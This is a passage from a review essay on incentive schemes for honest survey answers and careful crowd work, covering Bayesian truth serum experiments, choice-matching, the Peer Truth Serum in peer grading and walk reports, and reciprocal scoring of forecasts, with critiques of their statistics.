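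Weaver and Prelec conclude that BTS eliminated the bias. But the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the difference between 44% and 47% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The result is good evidence that BTS greatly reduced the bias, but a fair amount could have remained.

Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, had already run a similar test with a less impressive result. Lehmann averages their votes on two public goods and reports that 40% of students voted to donate when the donation was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. BTS lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, removing little more than a third of the bias. Warning people beforehand that hypothetical votes tend to be inflated worked about as well. BTS made a difference only among women and among people with little experience of experiments.

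Weaver and Prelec suggest that the two studies may have produced different results because their instructions differed. If so, the wording of the announcement matters a good deal, although small samples could also explain much of the difference.

### Coin tosses and dice

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to toss a coin five times and report the results, with a bonus of one cent for each head they reported. Nobody could check an individual toss, but about half of all tosses should have been tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43% tails. The 1,822 people in the BTS group heard that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top-scoring third of the group would earn an extra 50 cents. They reported 47% tails.

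If people only misreported tails as heads, and never the reverse, controls misreported about 14% of their tails and the BTS group about 6%. The effect is small in percentage points, but with nearly 20,000 tosses it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, people rolled a die five times and earned a cent for every point they reported. One BTS group, of 1,010 people, heard the announcement but saw no scores, while another, of 947, heard it and saw the current score of each possible answer while choosing. Both groups' reports were closer to what fair dice would produce than those of the 1,050 controls, but neither group matched it. Some people in every group claimed five sixes, which should happen once in 7,776 attempts. The two BTS groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported each number, but their totals over five rolls did differ. The group that saw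 the scores came closest to honest reporting of individual rolls.

Frank and colleagues also ran control groups whose expected pay matched that of the BTS groups, and the extra money did not make people more honest. The controls made predictions too, so the prediction task can't explain the result either.

### Pre-selected answers

The most careful evidence on ordinary surveys comes from Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019), in *Incentives in Surveys*. They recruited 864 Americans online and asked about their emotions the day before, difficult health choices, and 12 language terms, four of them invented. Half of the participants received a fixed $2.58. The other half received between $1.29 and $3.87 depending on their BTS score, with the same average.

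Some participants in each half saw a pre-selected answer. They could keep it with one click, but changing it meant dragging another answer into place. Baillon and colleagues pre-selected answers that most people would not have given, such as "no" to having felt a lot of enjoyment. Comparing these participants with those who saw no pre-selected answer shows how much pre-selecting an answer made people more likely to give it.

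Pre-selected answers became about 8 percentage points more common with fixed pay and about 5 points more common under BTS. The improvement came entirely from the questions about emotions, not the health questions, which asked people, for instance, to choose between ten years in poor health and fewer years in full health. Baillon and colleagues think that people answered the questions about emotions quickly and automatically, so a little more effort could make a difference. People who saw pre-selected answers spent an average of 769 seconds on the survey under BTS and 704 seconds with fixed pay. *Incentives in surveys* (2022), the published version, reaches the same conclusions.

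Without pre-selected answers, BTS had no detectable effect on any of the three kinds of question, including the invented terms, about a third of which participants claimed to recognise. Baillon and colleagues therefore failed to replicate Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, in which false claims fell from 24% to 13% without any payment to exaggerate, despite using groups about seven times as large. They call their result consistent with Weaver and Prelec, whom they mistakenly read as finding an effect only when people were also paid to exaggerate.

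Differences in design may be part of the reason. Baillon and colleagues told participants that some terms were invented, which could have made the control group more careful. Two of their four foils were "interjunction", a word people honestly think they know, and "capacitance", which some people do know. Even so, the result suggests that BTS helps mainly when people have a reason to answer untruthfully, such as a payment for lying or a default answer that is easier to leave unchanged.

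### Does the announcement do the work?

Lehmann argues that most of these experiments tested what he calls the intimidation method rather than BTS. This method consists of telling people that honesty will maximise their reward but not explaining how. An incentive can change someone's behaviour only through what she believes about it, so a respondent who has never seen the formula, or any scores it produced, can't react to it. She would have given the same answers if the experimenter had used a different formula or handed out the bonuses at random.

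Lehmann accepts that the method is robustly effective, but compares it to the "bogus pipeline", in which psychologists connect people to a machine and falsely tell them it detects lies. Researchers who used the method partly agree with him. Barrage and Lee called their version of BTS "faith-based" because they told participants what it was for but not why it should work. Frank and colleagues concede that threatening participants with an angry god might have worked as well as using an algorithm.

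The coin tosses support Lehmann more strongly than he says. BTS relies on people treating their own answers as evidence about other people's, but someone whose coin lands tails has learned nothing about anyone else's coin. If everyone tossed honestly and predicted an even split, heads and tails would both score about zero, and a person who lied would be a cent better off. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads expected others to report more heads, and they take this as evidence that BTS's main assumption held. But it could simply mean that people who lie expect others to lie. Since the formula gave people no reason to report a toss honestly, the announcement most likely caused the improvement.

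The donation study supports the same conclusion. When Weaver and Prelec computed the scores, a vote for donating earned 0.35 and a vote against earned −0.10, so the formula paid more for the answer that people tend to exaggerate. The participants did not know this when they voted, and the payments do not explain why they became more cautious about promising money.

Weaver and Prelec designed their second and third experiments to answer this objection. In the second, the rate of false claims among people who also earned 25 cents per claim fell by roughly 18 percentage points over the 60 items. They had heard the same announcement at the start, so it alone can't easily explain the change. More probably, they were tempted at first by the certain 25 cents and then saw on the screen that claiming unfamiliar names lost them money.

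The third experiment left out the announcement. Its 27 participants read only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and on those of earlier participants. Nobody mentioned truth, asked them to be honest or explained the payments. The participants made no predictions. After each item they saw what each answer paid, based on the final scores of the BTS group in the second experiment.

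Over the whole questionnaire, people who received the payments without the announcement claimed to recognise 19% of the foils, compared with 24% for the controls in the second experiment and 13% for people who had received the same payments with the announcement. Their false claims became less common as the questionnaire went on. In the last quarter, their rate of false claims was lower than that of either other group, but only the difference from the controls was statistically significant.

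Lehmann accepts this as evidence for BTS itself. It shows that people can work out from the payments alone that false claims cost them money. BTS reduced false claims by 11 percentage points. At face value, 5 of those points came from the payments and 6 from the announcement. The announcement worked from the first item, whereas the payments took time to work, so a short survey would get most of its benefit from the announcement.

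Those figures are weak evidence, however. Weaver and Prelec did not randomly assign people between the second and third experiments. Also, 27 people judged 20 foils each, but the reported test of the difference between 19% and 24% appears to treat the roughly 540 answers as independent. Someone who overclaims once is likely to do it again, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

The third experiment also left out the hardest part of BTS, which is that scores ordinarily depend on what everyone is doing at the time. Its payments were fixed in advance, based on the answers of people who had been told that honesty pays and had mostly answered honestly. The 27 participants only had to discover what paid best. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that members of a group who hadn't been told this would have no particular reason to expect honesty from one another. Such a group might learn to be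 honest, or it might settle on another strategy, as the candy players did.

Frank and colleagues also asked people to name their own pay, from 10 cents to $1, for taking a quiz on US state capitals. People who could see the scores chose quite differently from those who had only heard the announcement, with more asking for 80 cents and fewer for 50. Visible scores can therefore change answers, but without a known honest price, nobody can tell whether these answers were more truthful or whether people were just following the numbers on the screen.

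### Two replications with mixed messages

Two registered reports, studies whose plans reviewers approved before data collection, give reason to doubt that the announcement has a reliable effect, even if it accounts for most of the effect of BTS. Neither study had a benchmark for the truth, so they can show only whether BTS changes answers.

Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, put seven philosophical questions to 706 people in Britain. In an earlier study, Schoenegger had found that BTS changed the answers to four of them. This time it did not significantly change the answers to any, though one result narrowly missed the significance threshold. They also tested parts of BTS separately. One group was told that the third with the best "quality scores" would earn a bonus, with no mention of truth or MIT. Another group made predictions alongside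 its answers but could not earn a bonus. The first group's answers differed from those under BTS on two questions, and the second group's on one. Schoenegger and Verheyen found no clear pattern in these differences, and there may not be one.

In *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), 877 people said how far they agreed with statements that the researchers considered socially undesirable, such as statements about older workers. Neville and Williams expected the BTS groups to admit to more agreement, but those groups reported less, by about a third of a standard deviation.

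To make the promised bonus more believable, Neville and Williams also paid one of the two BTS groups half of it partway through the survey. This made no difference, so disbelief in the bonus doesn't seem to be the main problem. However, only 76% of that group could later say what share of participants would get a bonus.

People who hear that an algorithm is judging their answers may become more careful about how they look. Neville and Williams consider this backfire possible, but also admit they may have misjudged which answers their participants found embarrassing. Young, well-educated participants might find it acceptable to say that younger people are more productive, and those under BTS might have thought harder before agreeing. Either way, an announcement that reduces lies about coin tosses does not necessarily make people more candid about their prejudices.

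No study described here has separated the effect of the announcement from that of the formula by randomly varying both. In such a study, some people would hear that honest answers earn more but receive bonuses unrelated to their answers, while others would be paid by BTS without hearing the announcement. Until someone runs this study with a large sample and a known benchmark, the third experiment, with 27 participants, remains the best evidence that the formula matters.

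### Is the promise true?

The students in the urn experiment also read that honesty would pay best, which was true whatever anyone else reported. Under BTS, the same promise is true only if the other respondents are truthful and the theory's other assumptions hold. Lehmann points out that nobody can guarantee these conditions in advance, and calls the promise potentially deceptive.

Weaver and Prelec told respondents that "people who tell the truth score higher overall" and that truthful answers were the most likely way to maximise earnings. This was correct in their recognition experiments. In the first, people under BTS scored −0.99 on average for claiming to recognise a foil and 0.34 for admitting that they didn't. In the second, someone who was paid 25 cents per claim and claimed to recognise everything would have earned about 8 cents an item, whereas people in that group averaged 35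 cents.

But Weaver and Prelec also calculated BTS scores for the people in the first experiment who earned 10 cents a claim and had never heard of BTS. In that group, a false claim scored 0.23 and an honest denial 0.08. Enough people exaggerated, and few enough expected others to, that claims to recognize the invented names were more common than predicted. An honest person in such a group would score lower by believing the promise that honesty is rewarded. The promise therefore seems to be partly self-fulfilling, because it makes people more honest and the formula rewards honesty once they are.

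In other cases the promise was doubtful from the start. For coin tosses, the formula gave no basis for it. In the donation study, a person who truthfully voted against donating would have scored higher by voting in favour. This doesn't strictly refute Prelec's theorem, which concerns what a respondent should expect before the results are in, but a respondent who saw the scores might well feel misled. Lehmann adds that a well-known survey of psychologists promised to reward honesty while asking them how many of their colleagues would lie.

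A further problem is that only the top third of participants received the bonus in the first recognition experiment and in the studies by Frank and colleagues and by Schoenegger and Verheyen. Rewarding rank changes the best strategy, as it does in forecasting contests, so the proof that honesty pays no longer applies directly. Lehmann regards this as mostly a theoretical matter because participants rarely understand the payments. However, their understanding does not affect whether the promise that honesty pays is accurate.

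Weaver and Prelec reject the bogus pipeline on ethical grounds because it deceives people. Their own announcement is more defensible because they did calculate the scores and pay respondents accordingly, and because honesty is an equilibrium in theory. But it still asks respondents to rely on a claim they can't check and the researcher can't be sure of.

Lehmann fears that respondents who hear the claim too often will discover that it isn't quite right and stop trusting researchers' instructions. This would also affect other researchers, because many of them recruit the same people through platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. None of these experiments tested this prediction by telling respondents how the scores worked and then observing them in a later survey. Psychologists have used the fake lie detector successfully for decades, which suggests that this kind of trust can survive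 some deception. But the third recognition experiment shows that people learn from what they are paid, so they would presumably have learned to exaggerate if the payments had rewarded it, whatever the instructions said.

One remedy could be to tell respondents that honest answers earn the most on average as long as most other people are honest too. This one-sentence promise is closer to the theorem, but it might work less well because it could make respondents wonder how honest the others are. Lehmann suggests giving people different but equally correct explanations of the same payments to see whether they behave differently, and this promise would be a natural one to test.

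A researcher could also explain the payments in full. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee did this with their peer bets, but those are much simpler than BTS. Weaver and Prelec think the details of BTS could confuse people or encourage them to game the system. The candy game, whose players could see exactly what each claim would pay, supports the concern about gaming.

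## Surveys whose answers cannot be checked

In the surveys for which Prelec designed BTS, researchers can see whether a BTS group answers differently from a control group, but not which group is closer to the truth. Researchers often get around this by asking about things people would rather hide and treating a higher rate of admission as a sign of honesty.

### What psychologists admitted

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used this approach in a 2012 survey of research misconduct. They wrote to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. Respondents said whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, from leaving some measurements out of a paper to falsifying data.

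The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people for their own scores and gave money to charity instead. Psychologists in the BTS group chose one of five charities and read that the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as determined by an algorithm published in *Science*. The control group read only that the researchers would donate on behalf of each respondent. According to Neville and Williams, the donations totaled about $4,200, or roughly $2 per respondent.

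The table gives the results for seven of the practices. The last column shows how defensible the practice seemed to those who admitted it, from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible).

| Practice | Admitted, control | Admitted, BTS | Defensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.84 |
| Not reporting all experimental conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 1.77 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 1.76 |
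| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 1.66 |
| Excluding data after seeing how this affects the results | 38.2% | 43.4% | 1.61 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 1.50 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.16 |

Admissions were more common under BTS for nine of the ten practices. After a correction for ten comparisons, only the increases for stopping early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted were statistically significant. Admissions of falsification nearly tripled, but very few people made them, since 0.6% of a thousand respondents is six.

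The survey became well known for showing how common these practices were, but BTS had little effect on that result. Among psychologists who finished the questionnaire, 91% of the control group and 94% of the BTS group admitted at least one practice.

The highest estimates came from guesses about colleagues. Each respondent estimated what percentage of other psychologists had engaged in a practice, and what percentage of those would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the second guess gives another estimate of the true rate. If 20% admit something and respondents think only half of offenders would admit it, the estimate is 40%. John and colleagues took the geometric mean of the admission rate, the direct guess and this derived figure. For falsification, the result was 9%, more than five times the BTS group's admission rate.

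### When more admissions mean more honesty

John and colleagues argue that people have little reason to confess to something shameful they haven't done, but good reason to deny something they have. If so, nearly all false answers are denials, and a rise in admissions means fewer people are lying. Their argument seems reasonable for falsifying data, which could end a career and is hard to do without knowing it.

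They also predicted that guesses about colleagues would stay the same, because people have little reason to lie about them, and that admissions would rise most for the least defensible practices. The guesses were similar in both groups, so BTS did not simply make people give higher figures. The rise in admissions was strongly related to defensibility, but the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant when falsification was excluded.

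Loughran, Paternoster and Thomas found a similar pattern in 2014, when they asked young adults how willing they would be to break the rules in four imagined situations. Neville and Williams report that the average stated willingness to drive after drinking was 53.2% under BTS and 36.8% in the control group. BTS also changed the answers about cheating in an exam, but not about texting while driving or smoking marijuana. One explanation is that young people see less shame in the last two and so have less to hide.

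However, this pattern could also appear if respondents were trying to give the answer they thought the researchers expected. Someone who reads that an algorithm will judge her truthfulness, and then has to say whether she would drive drunk, may conclude that the researchers expect people to deny it. If she is unsure what she would do, a high figure may seem more honest. She would have less reason to think this about texting. Such uncertainty is probably more common with imagined behaviour than with past conduct, because she has no fact to remember.

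Even for past conduct, admissions can rise without anyone becoming more honest in the ordinary sense. John and colleagues gave 133 people at a conference a list of 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted an average of 3.8 practices, while those who chose among "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted 6.0. Neither group had an incentive to be truthful, yet the change of scale raised admissions by about 60%, far more than BTS did in the main survey. Some people who had done something once evidently didn't think it called for a "yes". BTS could have had a similar effect by making respondents search their memories or read the questions more strictly.

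Respondents may also be admitting to something more innocent than the researchers had in mind. Van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, included BTS among several methods for studying misconduct in four studies of 765 doctoral candidates in the Netherlands and Belgium. They described situations and asked whether the candidates would try to publish the results, rather than asking what the candidates had done. In one situation, a researcher got a significant result by deleting outliers (unusually high or low values).

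In the Netherlands, 48.8% of the candidates said they would try to publish. But van de Schoot and colleagues also invited them to explain their answers, and many wrote that they would do so only if the paper described the deleted outliers, which is ordinary good practice. When the researchers counted these answers as "no", the figure fell to about 12%. A method that raised the original figure would have looked like a success even if it had only led more people to imagine publishing with full disclosure.

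The written answers helped less with data fabrication, where wording was not the problem. In 22 cases the explanation contradicted the answer, and the researchers changed equal numbers from yes to no and from no to yes. This left the share of candidates who said they would try to publish fabricated data at 5.9%. Two later studies with a revised description found 9.6% and 13.4%. Some candidates gave pressure or a supervisor's approval as their reason. People who give such reasons for an answer that makes them look bad are probably telling the truth, so their comments are useful evidence when researchers have no other way to check the answers.

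Readers can also mistake admissions of a practice for a measure of how often it happens. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* recounts Fiedler and Schwarz's objection that a researcher who admits to a practice may have done it once or many times. At the conference, 64% of the admissions on the longer scale were "once or twice". Even if all researchers answered honestly about whether they had ever falsified data, their answers would not show how much of the published data is false.

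The inference is weakest when researchers have to guess which answer is embarrassing. Neville and Williams, who admit they may have guessed wrong, found significant differences between the groups on four of their ten statements. On three, the BTS groups moved towards the answer the researchers considered more acceptable. On the fourth, about discrimination against men, the BTS groups moved away from it.

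A better test compares survey answers with what people do when it costs them something. Neville and Williams describe three such studies. Howie, Wang and Tsai asked people before a product launch whether they would adopt the product, and BTS improved predictions of adoption by up to 36% over a reference model. Menapace and Raffaelli compared what people said they would pay for groceries with what they paid. On a scale where 1 means the two distributions coincide, the overlap was 0.51 under BTS and 0.23 without it. In Lee's study of donations to children with cancer, 61.3% said they would donate in a hypothetical choice, compared with 45.3% under BTS and 29.7% when the money was real.

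In each case BTS brought answers closer to what people actually did, though in Lee's study it removed only about half of the exaggeration. This makes it more plausible that BTS also improves answers that nobody can check. But these respondents were exaggerating something that made them look good, and promising less to a charity is easier than confessing to fraud.

### Expecting colleagues to lie

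Prelec's proof applies only to respondents who expect everyone else to be honest. If a psychologist expected some offenders to lie about what they had done, the proof did not show that honesty would earn her the largest donation.

Honesty might still have been the best choice, depending on whether people had correctly predicted the amount of lying. Suppose 40% of a large group have engaged in some practice. If people expect everyone to be honest, those who have done it predict 45% "yes" answers and the rest predict 30%. If they expect denials, they lower their predictions in proportion. The table shows the information score of each answer when offenders are honest and when half of them deny the practice.

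| Situation | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| All offenders admit it, as people expected | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Half deny it, but people expected none to | −0.57 | 0.23 |
| Half deny it, as people expected | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Half deny it, but people expected three quarters to | 0.82 | −0.13 |

In the second case, an offender who tells the truth scores much worse than one who lies. In the third, lying is just as common, but truthful offenders still score higher than liars because everyone had allowed for the lying in their predictions. In the last case, "yes" scores so high that an innocent person who foresaw the result would score best by confessing falsely. The formula compares answers with predictions, so it can't distinguish a true confession from a false one.

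Something like the last case seems to have happened in the survey of psychologists. For a few practices, the share of all respondents who admitted the practice was slightly larger than the share of offenders that respondents had expected to admit it. Offenders can't outnumber the whole group, so respondents must have predicted too few "yes" answers. The formula would therefore have rewarded admitting these practices whether or not the admission was true.

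The psychologists never saw any scores, so the rise in admissions is evidence about the effect of the announcement, not about the formula. John and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of asking for honesty from the effect of rewarding it.

An announcement can work only on people who believe it. In a 2018 survey by Bennett and colleagues, which Neville and Williams describe, people said how much extra they would pay for chicken raised under better welfare standards. One randomly chosen member of the BTS group would win up to £100, depending on how truthful their answers were. BTS made no significant difference to the amounts people gave, and only 59% of the group agreed that they had believed what the researchers told them about it. If two in five people ignore the announcement, its effect on the others must be fairly large to show in the average.

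### Philosophical questions

For abstract opinions, researchers can't even guess which answer people might want to hide. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, Schoenegger (2021) tried BTS on seven questions from published philosophical surveys. In one, a man called Charlie wants to learn how to change a lightbulb. Pranksters have filled a library shelf with fake manuals, and by luck Charlie picks the only genuine one. Participants said how far they agreed that he knows how to change a lightbulb.

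Of the 402 participants recruited through Prolific, 191 were in the control group and 211 in the BTS group, whose top third would earn an extra £1. The two groups' answers differed significantly on four of the seven questions. In the lightbulb case, 5% of the control group and 27% of the BTS group neither agreed nor disagreed, but on questions about truth and determinism, the BTS group's answers were further from the middle than the control group's.

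Schoenegger accepts that neither direction can count as more honest, but still recommends that philosophers adopt BTS, at an extra cost of about 30%, because it rewards honesty in theory and changes answers in practice. However, many things change answers without improving them. Unlike the control group, the BTS group had to predict other people's answers after each question, and it spent an average of 13.6 minutes on the survey instead of 8.3. Some participants may have thought harder as a result, and others may have grown tired.

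The evidence that answers changed at all is also weaker than it looks. The four significant results came from a goodness-of-fit test, which treats the control group's answers as exactly what to expect without BTS. But those answers came from only 191 people, and another 191 would have answered somewhat differently. With groups of this size, the test would give a p-value of 0.001 or lower about 10% of the time even if the groups differed only by chance. Schoenegger also reports a test that allows for chance variation in both groups, which gave significant differences on only two questions, the lightbulb case and the one about truth. A third test, which is better suited to continuous data, gave none.

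Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the study with the same questions, platform and announcement. This time the control group also made predictions, but only after answering all seven questions, so that both groups did similar amounts of work for their basic pay. They used a significance threshold of 0.007 instead of 0.05 to allow for the seven comparisons.

This time BTS had no significant effect even by the lenient test, and the lightbulb case, which had shown by far the largest change, showed nothing unusual. Schoenegger and Verheyen measured each difference with Cramér's V, which is zero when two groups answer identically. It averaged 0.087 over the seven questions. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.1 with groups this small, so the results show no sign of even a small effect.

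The researchers could have missed a small effect, though. Their main comparison covered only 348 people, fewer than in the original study. They had calculated that 333 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a V of 0.1, but that calculation assumes that 333 answers are compared with a pattern that is known exactly. They actually compared 170 people under BTS with a pattern estimated from 178 others. A test that allows for error in both samples would have had far less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

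The replication is therefore good evidence against changes as large as the one in the lightbulb case, but weak evidence against smaller ones. Using the lenient test, Schoenegger and Verheyen also found a few differences involving the groups that received only the bonus or only the prediction task, but none remained when they used a test that allows for chance variation in both groups.

### Choice-matching in Warsaw

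A newer method, choice-matching, keeps the prediction task but changes how it affects the payment. Each respondent answers the question and completes a second, scored task, such as predicting other people's answers. Her payment depends partly on her own score and partly on the average score of the people who gave the same answer. If she thinks that people who share her real view will make the best predictions, she should answer truthfully to be grouped with them.

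Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022), in *Incentivizing stated preference elicitation with choice-matching in the field*, applied choice-matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to a survey about a public good. They asked how much people would pay to install solar panels in public spaces in Warsaw, such as railway stations. According to the study's registration, *Field study of choice-matching for eliciting stated preferences* (Krawczyk and Zawojska, 2021), one version of the survey used choice-matching and the other offered no reward for truthfulness. Respondents in both versions could name any amount, and the versions differed only where choice-matching required it.

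The method depends on respondents holding an unusual belief. Someone who would pay 20 zlotys for the panels has to think that others who would pay 20 are better at predicting the survey's results than those who would pay 50. This follows if she treats her own view as evidence about other people and assumes that they do the same. But a person can easily have an opinion about solar panels without having thought about who predicts surveys well. If she sees no connection between the two, the payment gives her no reason to report her true amount rather than another.

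The Warsaw comparison has the same limitation as the survey of psychologists. Lower amounts under choice-matching could mean that people exaggerated less, but they could equally come from respondents who found the payment confusing and named a smaller sum to be safe.

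## Paid labelling, grading and forecasting without an answer key

Workers who are paid a few cents to classify a web page usually have no reason to lie, but they can earn more per hour by clicking without reading. Students who grade each other's work and forecasters whose questions will never be settled are also tempted to put in little effort. The payment therefore has to reward effort more than candour. Researchers can also test these payments more easily than those used in surveys about misconduct, because an expert can redo some of the work and count the errors.

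### Paying for a match

The ESP game, von Ahn and Dabbish's image-labelling game from 2004, was an early large-scale use of output agreement. Its players earned points, not money. In four months, 13,630 people produced nearly 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 images. Once enough pairs had agreed on a word for an image, the game banned that word, so later pairs had to find a less obvious one.

The banned words also helped players guess labels without looking at the image. If "beach" is banned, "sea" is a good guess. Weber, Robertson and Vojnović (2008), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that guessed from such patterns without seeing the images. It matched its human partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one banned word. A match is therefore weak evidence that both players studied the image.

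*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for online workers who analysed the content of a website. Workers did better than chance, though the results depended heavily on how hard the question was. The most accurate answers came from workers who had to think about how their peers would respond and whose pay depended on it. Most of the other incentives had weak effects. Thinking about other people's answers may have made workers look at the website again, so the payment formula may not explain all of the improvement. Because the experiment tested so many incentives, a few could also have appeared effective by chance.

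Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca describe some simpler experiments in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing using the Peer Truth Serum*. Harris found in 2011 that people screening job applications were more accurate when their pay depended on agreeing with a human resources expert. In 2013 Huang and Fu had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer did, which is surprising because a peer can be wrong. They also found that social pressure improved accuracy further, so workers may have cared more about being compared with a person.

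When most workers make the same mistake, output agreement rewards it. The Peer Truth Serum can offset this by paying more for a match on a rare answer. Faltings, Jurca, Pu and Tran tested it in 2014 on a counting task in which workers' answers were biased towards a number they had seen. They report in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that the bonuses corrected the bias and, in the best case, raised accuracy by 80%.

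### Students who graded quizzes

When the organizer fixes each answer's share in advance, the Peer Truth Serum pays workers most if they all give the rarest answer. Radanovic and colleagues closed this loophole by calculating the shares from the workers' own answers to a batch of similar tasks. If an answer makes up a share R of the other workers' answers in the batch, a worker who gives it receives

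α × (1/R − 1) if a peer on the same task gives the same answer

−α if the peer gives a different one

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale of the payments.

In their example, answer *a* has a 50% share, *b* has 30%, and *c* and *d* have 10% each. With α set at 1, a match on *a* pays 1 and a match on *c* pays 9. A worker who answers without looking at the task has a 50% chance of matching a peer if she picks *a* and a 10% chance if she picks *c*, so her expected pay is zero either way. If she does the task, finds that the answer is *b*, and thinks a peer has a 75% chance of finding the same, she expects 0.75/0.30 − 1, or 1.5. If everyone gives the same answer to every task, that answer's share is 100% and everyone earns zero.

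Radanovic and colleagues tried this in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Students marked one another's answers to three quizzes, using the correct solutions, and earned bonus points towards their grades. Teaching assistants marked the same answers as a benchmark. In each quiz, one group of students received a flat bonus, a second was scored by output agreement and a third by the new Peer Truth Serum. The groups swapped schemes between quizzes. Before marking, students completed a tutorial that explained their scheme and included a question about the points it would award.

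In the first two quizzes, each student marked four partial solutions, and the schemes made no significant difference. Radanovic and colleagues then had each student mark ten in the third quiz.

| Payment in the third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 14 | 12.0% |
| Output agreement | 16 | 10.5% |
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.9% |

Each student gave between 25 and 30 grades in that quiz, so those under the Peer Truth Serum made between one and two fewer mistakes than those with a flat payment. The p-values were 0.0497 for this comparison and 0.0255 for the comparison with output agreement. Neither would pass the usual threshold after a correction for two comparisons, even ignoring the earlier quizzes. Swapping the schemes was a sensible precaution against differences between the groups, but it offers little protection when the only significant results come from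 a single quiz, because the group under the Peer Truth Serum in that quiz may just have contained better graders.

The effect may have appeared only in the third quiz because grading ten solutions is more tedious than grading four, so students had more to gain from skimping. But grading ten solutions also measures a student's accuracy more precisely, which would make it easier to detect an effect that was already present in the earlier quizzes. The incentive was also weaker than it appears from the formula, because Radanovic and colleagues added a constant to every score to avoid negative bonuses. A student who graded blindly could still expect about half of the maximum bonus.

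### Workers who reported a walk

A larger trial with paid online workers produced no clear effect. Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance*, recruited 691 people through Clickworker, a German platform for small online jobs. Each person took a 15- to 20-minute walk or light run, recorded it with a phone app, and reported seven figures, such as distance, pace and calories burned. For the report, they received a fixed €1.05 and a chance to win €50.

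For 501 workers, the chance of winning depended on a version of the Peer Truth Serum for personal data. Nobody else had taken the same walk, so the researchers had to construct peers. To score a worker's reported distance, for example, they found the 50 people whose other six figures were most like hers. Her score was

ln(how common her distance was in that group ÷ how common it was among all workers)

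Another 90 workers had a fixed chance of winning. A further 100 also had a fixed chance but had to submit a screenshot of the app, and their data served as a stand-in for the truth.

Workers whose chances depended on the score read that a scientifically validated mechanism would assess how truthful their entries were, and that true and accurate entries would score higher. Diagrams showed them how the grouping worked, and they could click to see the formula. They also had to answer questions about the scheme. Each worker made only one report, with no feedback beforehand, and so could not learn from what they earned. The trial therefore combined the effect of the payments with the effect of announcing them, much like the BTS experiments that promised a reward for honesty.

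Some reports were impossible, such as one worker's claim to have burned 283,500 calories. After Timko and colleagues removed extreme values and invalid screenshots, the average figures under the Peer Truth Serum differed from those of the screenshot group by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for workers with a fixed chance (p = 0.054 for the gap between the two). With the extreme values left in, the Peer Truth Serum group looked slightly worse, but the data were so noisy that the comparison means little. Extreme values were about equally common in both groups, at 20% and 22% of reports, so the payments did little to stop the most careless reporting.

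Averages are a crude measure of accuracy, because a group that invented ordinary-looking walks would score well. The researchers also recruited the groups one after another. Most of the Peer Truth Serum group walked in winter and the screenshot group in spring, so some of the differences between groups may reflect how people actually walked.

The trial also shows how hard it is to tell whether workers understand a scheme. Of those paid by the Peer Truth Serum, 95% said afterwards that truthful and accurate reporting had been the best strategy. But 97% of the workers with a fixed chance said the same, although accuracy made no difference to their pay. Both groups may have said what they thought a decent worker should say.

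The explanation may also have driven people away. Of those who opened the study, 64% completed it under the Peer Truth Serum, compared with 81% of those offered a fixed chance. Timko and colleagues note that 25 people left after reading about the earnings, and infer from their wrong answers that they had trouble with the calculation. The remaining workers are therefore two differently selected groups, which affects any comparison between them. In an earlier version of his review, Lehmann (2024) partly blames the shortage of good tests on this difficulty of explaining complex mechanisms, and suggests starting with simple ones.

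### Forecasters scored against other forecasters

A forecast of the effect of a policy that no government adopted can't be scored against an outcome. For such questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting forecasters with good track records into two groups and paying each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

One of their two studies tested a related payment on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, people recruited through Prolific forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. Everyone earned $5, and five people in each of three groups won $100. In one group, the prizes went to the forecasters closest to the actual outcomes. In another, they went to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, the top forecasters from the tournament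 on political events. In the control group, the winners were drawn at random. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, a little over 420 per group. The researchers measured errors in standard deviations, with the control group's average set at zero, so lower figures are better.

| Prizes awarded for | Median error | Median time | Median sources used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.34 | 37 minutes | 1.0 |
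| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes | 1.5 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes | 1.35 |

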